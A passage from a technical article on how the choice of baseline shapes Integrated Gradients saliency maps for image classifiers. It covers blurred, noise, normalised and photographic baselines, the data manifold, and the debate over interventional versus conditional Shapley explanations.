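However, this baseline contains much information about the input. It looks like a high-contrast photographic negative, in which the killer whale is a white shape with black patches. A network may well recognise the shape. The attributions would then explain why the network scores the picture higher than its negative, and evidence that both images share, such as the outline, could get too little credit. Tan raises the same objection to any baseline that takes information from the input.

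The sharp threshold can also give opposite attributions to pixels that look identical. Two neighbouring pixels with intensities of 0.49 and 0.51 have baseline values of 1 and 0, so they differ from the baseline by −0.51 and 0.51. If the network has the same average gradient at both, one gets a positive attribution and the other an equally large negative one. A smooth grey wall could therefore appear as a mixture of evidence for and against the class.

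### Blurred images

A blurred baseline is also made from the input, but by removing detail instead of inverting the image. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with a width $\sigma$ that the user chooses. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed blurring as a natural way to delete part of a picture, and the Distill article later adapted the idea for IG. Absence here means that the viewer can no longer make out the details, as when an image is out of focus.

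The pixel difference is then the input minus its own local average, so it is large where a pixel stands out from its neighbours. Consider a row of six pixels that crosses from black to white, and a simple blur that averages each pixel with the one on either side:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred baseline | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
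| Difference | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The outermost pixels have neighbours of their own colour, so only the two pixels where the colour changes can receive an attribution. A blurred baseline so favours outlines and fine textures such as fur, and suppresses smooth areas of any colour. With a narrow blur, the interior of the killer whale's black back gets no attribution, just as with a black baseline, although the whale's outline can now get attribution on both sides.

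The pixel differences between an image and its blurred copy would trace an object's outline even if the network's gradients were equally large everywhere. This makes blurred baselines hard to judge by eye, because a map that traces the outline looks convincing either way.

The width $\sigma$ determines how much the blur removes. If it is very small, the baseline is almost identical to the input, so the output changes little and there is little to attribute. As it grows, the baseline approaches a uniform image in the picture's average colour and takes on the blind spot of that colour. At intermediate widths, the baseline keeps large patches of colour and rough shapes. If a network gives the sharp picture a probability of 0.9 for "killer whale" and the blurred one a probability of 0.6, the attributions explain only the 0.3 that the detail adds. They cannot show whether the network relies on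 the blue of the sea, because the blue is present at both ends of the path.

Shuffling the pixels keeps the picture's colours but destroys their arrangement. *Back to the Baseline* includes it among the ways to replace removed pixels. If a shuffled image were the IG baseline, any pixel whose colour stayed the same would get zero attribution, and this would happen more often for common colours. In a picture that is 40% black, about 40% of the black pixels would get zero because their baseline value would also be black.

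### Noise

A uniform noise image draws every channel of every pixel at random from the valid range. Using it assumes that an absent pixel was equally likely to have had any value. No colour always matches this baseline, and a black pixel usually gets a baseline value well above black. In *Integrated gradients for a ResNet model trained on Imagenet dataset*, the software company Seldon explains a picture of a cat using black and noise baselines and comments that the maps can differ considerably.

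A single noise image leaves gaps in random places. For a value that is not near either end of the range, the baseline has a 10% chance of falling within 0.05 of it. In a 224-by-224 colour image, that could affect up to about 15,000 values. Another draw would put the gaps elsewhere, so the map changes from run to run. Kapishnikov and colleagues object to random baselines for this reason, and because the random weights can create patterns that have nothing to do with the network. Averaging over many noise images fills the gaps but takes more computation.

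Noise is not quite even-handed about colour either. The expected size of the pixel difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_i - x'_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[x_i^2 + (1 - x_i)^2\big],$$

which is 0.5 for a black or white value but only 0.25 for mid-grey. Middle tones therefore tend to get smaller weights than extremes do, because they are never far from any other value.

A Gaussian noise baseline can be independent of the input or centred on it. *Back to the Baseline* uses the first kind, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The Distill article uses the second, adding a random disturbance $\varepsilon_i$ to each pixel of the input and keeping the result within the valid range. Ignoring that restriction, the input minus the baseline is $-\varepsilon_i$ at each pixel. This difference has the same distribution for every colour, so the baseline suppresses no colour in particular.

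When Gaussian noise is centred on the input, small disturbances are the most likely, so gaps in the attributions can be more common than with uniform noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 38% of the values fall within 0.05 of the input. The object also stays visible in the baseline, which leaves little to attribute. A larger standard deviation reduces both problems, and as it grows the baseline approaches uniform noise.

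Margeloiu and colleagues tried uniform noise and Gaussian noise centred on the input as baselines for images of skin lesions. With an ordinary network, the maps still did not follow the changes of colour within a melanoma. The maps followed these changes much better when the network had been trained to resist adversarial examples. Margeloiu and colleagues judged this by eye on a handful of pictures, but it suggests that avoiding a blind spot allows a pixel to get credit without guaranteeing that it will. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) also criticises both noise and black baselines for being unlike the pictures a network has seen in training.

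### An all-zero baseline is not always black

Most image classifiers do not receive raw pixel values. For networks trained on ImageNet, the software commonly subtracts the average $\mu$ of each colour channel and divides by its standard deviation $s$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{s}.$$

After normalisation, an array of zeros represents the average colour, $x_i = \mu$. With the usual ImageNet averages of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, that is a slightly brownish grey. Black becomes about −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80 in the three channels. Other networks expect values between −1 and 1, where zero is mid-grey and −1 is black.

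For a network that takes normalised inputs, an array of zeros is a mid-tone baseline, so the attribution map misses middle tones. A user may wrongly believe that the baseline is black and that the map misses black pixels. Noise needs the same care, because values drawn between 0 and 1 after normalisation cover only intensities from 0.485 to 0.714 in the red channel, less than a quarter of the range.

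The remedy is to make the baseline as an ordinary picture and put it through the same preprocessing as the input. The attributions then do not depend on the units. Normalisation divides each pixel difference by $s$, but it also multiplies each gradient by $s$, and the two factors cancel:

$$(z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{s} \times s\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

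Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when a baseline does not follow such a change. They trained a network with three layers on MNIST digits whose values ran from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every value, so that they ran from −1 to 0. To compensate for the shift $m$, they changed only the constants in the first layer:

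$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m, \qquad w^\top (x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1 .$$

Every neuron after that computes the same thing in both networks, so their outputs, gradients and 98.3% accuracy are identical. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable explanation should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The plain gradient maps agreed. The IG maps also agreed when the baseline was a black image, which they defined as an image filled with the lowest value in the dataset, 0 for the first network and −1 for the second. The IG maps disagreed when the baseline was an array of zeros for both networks, because zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. IG can therefore credit only the ink in the first map and only the background in the second. The same thing happens in the two-pixel example. After subtracting 1, the input is $(0, -1)$, and a baseline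 of zeros moves all the credit from the bright pixel to the dark one, although the function has not changed. This is the problem with Cui and Fan's appeal to zero as the natural starting point.

Kindermans and colleagues then broke the black baseline as well. They added a picture of a checkered box to every digit and again adjusted the constants to cancel it. An image filled with the lowest value no longer corresponded to a black image in the original encoding, and the checkered pattern appeared in the attributions. In a last experiment they designed the shift so that the gradient multiplied by the input would reproduce a drawing of a cat. For a desired map $\hat{s}$, the required shift is

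$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial F / \partial x} - x .$$

The shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. IG showed the cat with both the black and the all-zero baseline, even though the network's predictions had nothing to do with cats.

A user who knows the transformation can avoid these failures. Adding $m$ to both the baseline and the input leaves the pixel differences and all the gradients on the path unchanged, so IG gives the same map for both networks. The experiment is therefore evidence against recipes such as "use zeros" or "use the lowest value" more than against IG itself. Kindermans and colleagues accept that suitable normalisation would undo their shifts, but point out that it would not cover every transformation. They also note that anyone would spot a cat in the explanation of a digit, but a similar error in an audio or language model could go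 unnoticed.

The table lists the synthetic baselines with the meaning each gives to absence, assuming that the user has allowed for preprocessing.

| Baseline | What absence means | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No light | Black and dark pixels |
| White | Full brightness | White and pale pixels |
| Mean colour | The average colour of the dataset or picture | Pixels near that colour |
| Average of black and white maps | Black and white in equal parts | Mid-grey pixels, if the gradients on the two paths are similar |
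| Maximum distance | The opposite extreme of each value | No colour, but the baseline keeps the input's outlines |
| Blur | Loss of fine detail | Smooth areas and large patches of colour |
| Uniform noise, one draw | Any value, equally likely | Random pixels, middle tones more often |
| Gaussian noise around the input, one draw | A random disturbance of the actual value | Random pixels, more of them when the noise is weak |

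## Why synthetic baselines leave the data manifold

The blind spots of synthetic baselines come from one factor in the formula for IG, the pixel difference $x_i - x'_i$. The other factor is the average gradient along the path. IG computes these gradients on intermediate images that may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and training does little to make the network's gradients meaningful on such images.

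### Photographs among all pixel arrays

There are $256^{150{,}528}$ possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour channel, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static. Photographs are a tiny minority because their pixels depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, edges continue over many pixels, and shadows fall on the side away from the light.

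Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, express this dependence as a set of equations. Suppose that $d$ hidden factors, such as an object's position and the direction of the light, determine all $n$ values of an image apart from a little noise. An image can then change in only $d$ independent directions and still resemble the data, so its values satisfy $n - d$ constraints:

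$$\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, n - d.$$

The images that satisfy all the constraints form the data manifold. For photographs, nobody can write the constraints down or say exactly how large $d$ is. Deciding whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) therefore requires some other measure of how much it differs from the training data, and different measures can give different results.

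### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a network until its outputs on the training images are right, but has no direct effect on its outputs for very different images. Frye and colleagues point out that a model's output on the data doesn't change if we add to its formula any of the constraints that define the data manifold, because each constraint is zero there.

In a dataset of two-pixel images where both pixels of each image have the same value, the only constraint is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. The three models below give the same output for every such image, so no amount of training data could distinguish them. The table shows their IG attributions for the input $(1, 1)$ with two baselines.

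| Model | Baseline (0, 0): attributions | Total | Baseline (0.2, 0.6): attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | 2 and −1 | 1 | 1.6 and −0.4 | 1.2 |

The baseline $(0.2, 0.6)$ violates the constraint, and the models give it different outputs, so even their attribution totals differ. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, every image on the path has equal pixels and the totals agree, but the second pixel still gets 0, 0.5 or −1, depending on the model. These attributions differ because each gradient measures the effect of changing one pixel alone, and such a change leaves the manifold even if the starting image is on it.

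*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when all the training data lie in a linear subspace, a trained two-layer ReLU network is very likely to have a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace, even at points inside it. The fewer dimensions the data occupy, the larger this gradient is. Gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only by adding combinations of training inputs, so the part of those weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. The theorem does not directly apply to image classifiers, because they have many more layers and photographs don't lie in a linear subspace, but it shows how gradients can be large for reasons unrelated to the data.

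### Unrealistic baselines and unrealistic paths

IG divides the difference between the network's outputs at the image and at the baseline among the pixels. If the baseline is unrealistic, the network's output there may be an arbitrary result of training, which can distort this total. Unrealistic images along the path can also distort each pixel's share, although they don't change the total.

If a baseline is far from the manifold, the first part of the path from it to the input is too. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* suggests that there may be no single baseline that suits every input and stays close to the dataset. But even a perfectly realistic baseline does not guarantee a realistic path, as the paths from a black image, from noise and from another photograph show.

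With a black baseline, the intermediate images are darkened copies of the input, $\alpha x$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the image looks like an underexposed photograph, which many training sets contain. At $\alpha = 0.02$, the brightest possible pixel has a value of about 5 out of 255, so an ordinary image file could store only six levels per channel. IG does not round the values, so the network receives detail that such a file could not hold. The path becomes more realistic as it approaches the input.

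When the baseline is uniform noise, the intermediate images are noisy copies of the input. The noise has a standard deviation of about $0.29\,(1 - \alpha)$, or 37 levels out of 255 at the halfway point and 7 levels at $\alpha = 0.9$. The last part of the path therefore resembles photographs taken in poor light with a sensitive sensor. Closer to the baseline, neighbouring pixels are almost unrelated, which almost never happens in photographs. Unlike the darkened copies, these images add fine detail that the input does not contain.

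When the baseline is another photograph, the path to the input is realistic at both ends but unrealistic in the middle. If the input shows a killer whale and the baseline a goldfinch, the halfway image shows both animals, each half-transparent. It also looks washed out. If the two photographs are unrelated and have equal contrast, the blend has only about 71% of that contrast, because light areas of one often overlap dark areas of the other.

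The double exposures leave the manifold because it is curved. If two images satisfy a linear constraint such as $x_1 = x_2$, any mixture of them does too, but this may fail for a curved constraint. For example, the points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, but their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies well inside it. Some networks are trained on blended photographs with blended labels, so double exposures are closer to their training data. For other networks, a straight path between two photographs can cross a large region without any training data. A curved path could avoid this region, but finding one requires a model of what photographs look like.

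In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) show that a function's behavior far from an input can change the attributions at that input. They used functions of two variables so that they could see the whole input space. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle and recorded the attributions at a fixed point far from the bump. The IG attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight path from the baseline to that point. They call this effect a shadow. Their method, which replaces single intermediate images with averages over many perturbed ones, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

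The bump can change the attributions without changing the output at either end of the path. If the bump lies slightly to one side of the path, the function slopes across it. This slope adds to one variable's attribution and subtracts the same amount from the other's. In an image classifier, a strange response to double exposures could move credit between pixels in the same way, and the completeness check would not detect it.

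### Where on the path the output changes

How much harm an unrealistic segment does depends on how much it contributes to the attributions. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) examines the contribution of each part of the path. In its example, a picture of a harvester with a grey baseline, Inception-v3's logit for the correct class rises mainly over the first third of the path and then stays nearly constant, although the picture still gains two thirds of its contrast. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a similar early rise for Inception V4.

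Miglani and colleagues split the path where the logit first completes 90% of its rise. Completeness applies to each part separately:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^{\text{early}} = 0.9\,\big[F(x) - F(x')\big], \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^{\text{late}} = 0.1\,\big[F(x) - F(x')\big].$$

The table gives averages over 2,500 ImageNet photographs with an all-zero baseline. The size ratio compares the L1 norms (sums of absolute values) of the late and early attributions. The last two columns give the cosine similarity of each part to the complete set of attributions. A similarity of 1 means the two are proportional.

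| Network | Where the early part ends | Late size ÷ early size | Similarity, early to complete | Similarity, late to complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% of the path | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For Inception-v3, 90% of the total therefore comes, on average, from the first 28% of the path. With a grey baseline, the images there have at most 28% of the input's contrast and look like the photograph behind thick fog. Most of the change that IG is meant to explain thus comes from the part of the path that least resembles the training data. This is because IG has to cover the network's change from not recognising the object to recognising it, which may happen long before the picture looks normal.

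But the late part still has a large effect on the saliency map. Its attributions add up to only 10% of the total because positive and negative values nearly cancel, but for Inception-v3 their combined size, ignoring sign, is two and a half times that of the early ones. The complete map therefore resembles the late part more than the early part. In the examples Miglani and colleagues show, the late attributions also look noisier. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) still lists noisy gradients from saturated regions among the main weaknesses of path methods.

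Miglani and colleagues propose keeping only the early segment of the IG path, even though its images are unrealistic. They compared the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels with that of removing the lowest-ranked ones, with a larger difference indicating a better ranking. For Inception-v3, the early segment scored 0.284, the complete attributions 0.249 and the late segment 0.157, and the other two networks gave the same order. Small changes to the input also altered the early attributions least. These results are some evidence that gradients on unrealistic images can be informative. However, the ranking test replaced pixels with zeros, the same value as the baseline, so it also relied on unrealistic images and may have favoured gradients computed close to that baseline.

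Explaining a probability instead of a logit changes the balance between the two parts. If we ignore the other classes' logits, the softmax multiplies the gradient by $P(1 - P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the class being explained. This factor is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $P = 0.99$. The late gradients therefore shrink as $P$ approaches 1, and the map depends more on the part of the path where $P$ was intermediate. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradients along the path before trusting a map. With a black or grey baseline, the plot also shows how faint the picture was when the network began to recognise it.

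### Do blurred and mean images stay near the data?

A blurred copy of the input and the average training image look like better baselines than a black image or noise. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this by drawing a two-feature input space with a shaded region where the data lie. The path from an all-zero baseline starts outside this region, where training does not constrain the gradients, while the path from a blurred baseline stays inside. The drawing shows what a good path would look like, but it is not a measurement of what happens with photographs.

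How realistic the path from a blurred copy is depends on the width of the blur. Let $k$ be the fraction of contrast that the blur leaves in details of a given size. On the path, those details have the fraction

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,k$$

of their original contrast. For large shapes, $k$ is close to 1 and almost nothing changes. For fine texture, $k$ is close to 0 and the contrast grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Halfway along the path from a heavily blurred copy, the image is therefore not a moderately blurred photograph. It has sharp edges at about half strength on top of a soft glow, as if the photographer had used a soft-focus filter.

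A blurred image keeps the colours and layout of the scene, so it is probably less strange to a network than static or a double exposure. With a light blur, the whole path from baseline to input may well stay close to the data, since many training photographs are slightly out of focus, but the blur removes little evidence, which leaves little to explain. A heavy blur removes more, but few photographs are equally blurred from foreground to background. Experiments that measure both information removal and closeness to the data distribution find a trade-off between them.

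Sarpong and Commey also describe the mean image as "on or near the data manifold", but add that it can be highly atypical. For ImageNet it is an almost uniform grey, because the differences between photographs average out at every position. It is close to the data only in a limited sense. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent training images and $\mu$ is the mean image, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - X'\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X - \mu\|^2 .$$

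A photograph is about 1.4 times as far from another photograph as it is from the mean image, measured by root-mean-square pixel distance. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test based on that distance could rate a plain grey image as more typical than a real photograph, even though no viewer would mistake the grey image for a photograph. The mean image satisfies every linear constraint that the data satisfy, but it may violate nonlinear ones. For example, the mean of the points on a circle is the centre, which is not on the circle.

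If the images are very similar, such as aligned face photographs, their mean can still look like a blurry example of the data. For a collection as varied as ImageNet, the mean image should count as a single-colour baseline.

### True to the model or true to the data?

This matters only if an explanation should avoid unrealistic images, which researchers dispute. The dispute began with Shapley values, which require a model's output when some features are present and others absent. The interventional approach fills in the absent features with values from any training example, whether or not they fit the features that are present. The conditional approach uses only values that plausibly occur together with the features that are present.

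Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional approach. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers a user feeds into the program. Two properties may always occur together in the world, but anyone can change one number without changing the other. They argue that, because these numbers cause the output, an explanation of the program should describe what happens when the numbers change, and may use any input the program accepts.

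Their example has the same structure as the two-pixel dataset. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is $f = x_1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the output exceeds its average by 0.5. The interventional approach attributes all of this difference to $x_1$. The conditional approach attributes 0.25 to each feature, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues regard the attribution to $x_2$ as a mistake, since the model never uses $x_2$.

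Frye and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ behave identically on every data point, so they should have the same explanation, and only the conditional approach guarantees this. They warn that the interventional approach lets a developer hide what a model depends on. To demonstrate this, they trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its direct use of sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional Shapley value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values remained similar to those of the original network.

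Frye and colleagues also argue that a model's outputs on impossible inputs are unreliable. They tested this on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In normal points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector classified every point correctly, so they expected those five features to get the largest Shapley values for each outlier. The interventional approach failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest. It combined features from different points, which created new outliers that distorted the explanations. The conditional approach made far fewer errors.

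However, the test assumes that a correct explanation matches how the data were generated. A defender of the interventional approach could reply that the detector does respond to those artificial outliers, and that an explanation of the detector should include that response.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a different answer from the bank's model. Using real loan records, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by both approaches and set the highest-ranked ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they used the interventional ranking. This result is almost guaranteed because their model is linear before its final conversion to a probability, so a feature's interventional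 value is exactly the change in the linear score when that feature moves from its average to its actual value.

A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Here the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gives credit to correlated genes that the model left out.

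*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) extends the dispute to IG and classes fixed baselines as interventional references. Hentschel objects that the path from a synthetic neutral point may cross regions absent from the model's training data, and uses observed inputs as baselines instead. These baselines are realistic, but for photographs, the intermediate images on the straight path are still blends of the baseline and the input.

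No baseline can make IG fully true to the data in Frye and colleagues' sense. In the two-pixel example, the three models get different attributions even with a realistic baseline and path. Janzing and colleagues would accept this result because the models use their inputs differently. Their argument allows a black baseline but gives no reason to prefer it to any other valid image.

Even a user who wants an explanation of the model itself must decide which of its behaviours to explain. An engineer testing whether attackers can fool a network needs to know how it responds to unrealistic images, because attackers can submit any array of pixels. A doctor who wants to know why the network found disease in a photograph of a retina has less reason to care how it responds to an almost black copy of that photograph.

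## Why one dataset image can dominate the saliency map

A real photograph avoids two faults of a black baseline, because it lies on the data manifold and doesn't cause any single colour to be left out of the map. But IG explains the difference between the input and the baseline, so an object in the photograph can show up in a map that is meant to explain the input.

### The baseline's own map is subtracted

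The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, whose gradients are the same everywhere on the path. If the output is the sum of the terms $w_i x_i$, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = w_i (x_i - x'_i) = w_i x_i - w_i x'_i .$$

The first term is a weight multiplied by a pixel value. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect such products to debug linear models. IG gives the same numbers from a black baseline. The second term is the same product for the baseline photograph, so the attributions are the input's map of these products minus the baseline's map. The table shows this calculation for three pixels.

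| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Input | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Baseline photograph | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | |
| Input explained from black | 1.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Baseline photograph explained from black | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Input explained from the photograph | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

With a black baseline, the second pixel has the smallest attribution because it is almost dark in the input. With the photograph as the baseline, the second pixel's attribution is half the size of the first pixel's because the photograph is bright there. The third pixel disappears from the map because the input and the photograph have the same value there.

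Suppose now that the user picks the baseline at random from a collection in which pixel $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The expected squared difference at that pixel is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 = (x_i - \mu_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2 .$$

The first part depends on the input, and the second comes entirely from the baseline. The second part is larger when the input is within one standard deviation of the mean. For ImageNet's red channel, with the usual mean of 0.485 and standard deviation of 0.229, that range is 0.256 to 0.714. At an input value of 0.5, the second part makes up over 99% of the expected squared difference. If the input comes from the same dataset as the baseline, the two parts are equal on average.

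The baseline image shows up most clearly in the saliency map where the input is smooth. Suppose the input shows a killer whale in a flat grey sea and the baseline shows a goldfinch. Wherever the sea has the constant value $c$, the pixel difference is $c - x'_i$, so the differences form a photographic negative of the goldfinch picture. In a linear model with similar weights across that area, the saliency map would show the goldfinch in the sea.

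For a deep network, IG multiplies this difference by gradients that vary from pixel to pixel. If the network ignores the sea, the bird will be faint in the saliency map. But IG computes the gradients on blends in which the bird is visible, so they may be large where the bird is. These points follow from the formula, but it takes an experiment to find out how strongly a particular photograph shows through with a particular network.

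### Published traces of the baseline

The clearest published case is artificial. In the experiments by Kindermans and colleagues on MNIST digits, a checkered box and a drawing of a cat appeared in IG maps after a shift $m$ of the input that the network's constants cancelled. The shift has the same effect as a change of baseline. If the second network satisfies $F_2(x + m) = F_1(x)$, substituting this into the formula for IG gives

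$$\mathrm{IG}^{F_2}(x + m,\; x') = \mathrm{IG}^{F_1}(x,\; x' - m).$$

Explaining the shifted digit from a black baseline is thus the same as explaining the original digit from a black baseline minus the checkered box. The box appears in the map because it is in the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues note that without their limit on the size of the shift, the map would have shown only the cat. These baselines contain values below black, which no photograph has. MNIST digits also have large empty areas where a foreign pattern is easy to see.

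Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, come closer to the case of a real photograph. They subtract randomly chosen ImageNet images from a picture of a Doberman and show the results beside the difference from a black image. They conclude that a plain pixel difference has little to do with the picture being explained and produces noise. The comparison covers only the pixel differences, which are one factor of the attribution formula, so it does not show how far the gradients would suppress the noise.

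### Swapping the two pictures

Exchanging the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every attribution. To derive this, start the path at $x$ and end it at $x'$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x', x) = (x'_i - x_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x + \beta (x' - x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\beta .$$

Replacing $\beta$ with $1 - \alpha$ turns the intermediate image into $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The path therefore visits the same images in the opposite order, and the average gradient is unchanged. Only the pixel difference changes sign, so

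$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x', x) = -\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x').$$

This holds for any network as long as $F$ stays the same. (The $m$-step sum includes the gradient at the input but not the one at the baseline, so in practice the two results differ slightly when $m$ is small.)

Swapping the image and the baseline does not change a map of absolute values, such as those in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. If $F$ is the "killer whale" logit, the map for the whale with the goldfinch as baseline is identical to the map for the goldfinch with the whale as baseline. A viewer can't tell from the map which picture is being explained, and one who sees it laid over the whale will naturally read every bright patch as evidence from the whale picture.

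A signed map is slightly more informative, because its total is positive if the input has the higher output and negative if the baseline does. But with two classes, even the signs can fail to distinguish the pictures. Since $P_2 = 1 - P_1$, switching from $P_1$ to $P_2$ reverses every sign, and swapping the input and baseline reverses them again. The map explaining why the first picture belongs to class 1 is therefore identical to the map explaining why the second belongs to class 2.

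### A baseline from the same class

If the baseline shows the same kind of object as the input, the network may give both pictures nearly the same output. Suppose both are photographs of goldfinches, and the network gives the goldfinch class a probability of 0.95 for the input and 0.93 for the baseline. By completeness, the attributions then add up to only 0.02.

However, the individual attributions need not be small. In the three-pixel model, the image $(0.3, 0.9, 0.1)$ has an output of 1.4, the same as the input's output. With this image as the baseline, the attributions are 1.2, −0.8 and −0.4, which sum to zero. Their absolute values still add up to 2.4, the same total as with the black baseline or the first photograph.

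The same can happen with photographs, because two goldfinches in different poses, on different branches, may differ at almost every pixel. Software usually scales a map's colours to its own largest values, so a map whose attributions sum to an output change of 0.02 can look as vivid as one whose attributions sum to 0.9. Dividing the map's total by the sum of its absolute values helps detect this problem. In the three-pixel model, the ratio is 0.58 with a black baseline, 0.33 with the first photograph and 0 with the second. A low ratio can have other causes, such as noisy gradients near the input, but it always means that the positive and negative attributions mostly cancel.

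The difference to explain may be larger with logits. In a two-class network, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, but they correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9 between the two logits. The attributions then reflect how far each picture lies beyond near-certainty, which users seldom want to know.

A random baseline has a one in a thousand chance of sharing the input's class when the dataset has 1,000 equally common classes, and a one in two chance when it has only two. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with microscope slides of tissue, where their networks separated tumours from healthy tissue or distinguished two or three types of cancer. They report that baselines from the input's own class made the explanations less discriminating, so they drew baselines from the opposite class, but they give no measurements comparing the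 two choices. Their inputs were also lists of features extracted from patches of the slide, not pixels.

### A baseline from another class

A photograph of something else usually has a near-zero score for the class being explained, so the total is close to the input's whole score, just as with a suitable black image. What changes is the way IG divides it. Consider a model of two pixels,

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2,$$

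where the first pixel is evidence for a whale and the second is evidence for a bird. The input $(1, 0)$ shows only the whale. From a black baseline, the first pixel gets an attribution of 1 and the second gets 0. From the baseline $(0, 1)$, which shows only the bird, each gets 1. Half the credit now goes to a place where the input is empty, because a bird was there in the other picture.

The second attribution correctly explains why the model scores this picture higher than the other one, since the absence of a bird accounts for half of the difference. But it is an artefact for a reader who wants to know what in this picture looks like a whale.

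Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that users should choose the comparison deliberately. They draw on research in cognitive psychology, which finds that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. A student who gets a B+ from automatic grading software learns more from a comparison with the papers that got an A−, the next grade up, than from a comparison with all papers. On this view, a baseline can contain information as long as the user reads the attributions relative to it. Sundararajan and colleagues, by contrast, wanted everything visible in the map to belong to the input.

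Merrick and Taly's loan example shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. A model gave an applicant with a high income a default risk of 0.28, so the application was rejected. Compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received a Shapley value of 0.00. Compared with accepted applications only, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. A user who saw only the first set of values would have thought these features were irrelevant to the rejection.

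According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), an explanation against a single reference $r$ answers "Why $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$?", while one against the average output answers "Why $f(x)$ rather than $\mathbb{E}(f(x))$?" The average output may not correspond to any possible input, whereas a single photograph is a concrete reference that the user can look at. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the reference data to suit the contrastive question, and suggests that a bank's customer can relate more easily to similar customers than to the whole training set.

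Comparing two images is most useful when they differ mainly in what separates their classes. IG compares pixels at the same position in each image. This makes sense if both contain a centred digit, but little sense for a whale and a goldfinch photographed in different places, because the map mixes the difference between the animals with differences in background, lighting and position. Medical comparisons with normal images and baselines made by editing the input are both meant to remove such irrelevant differences.

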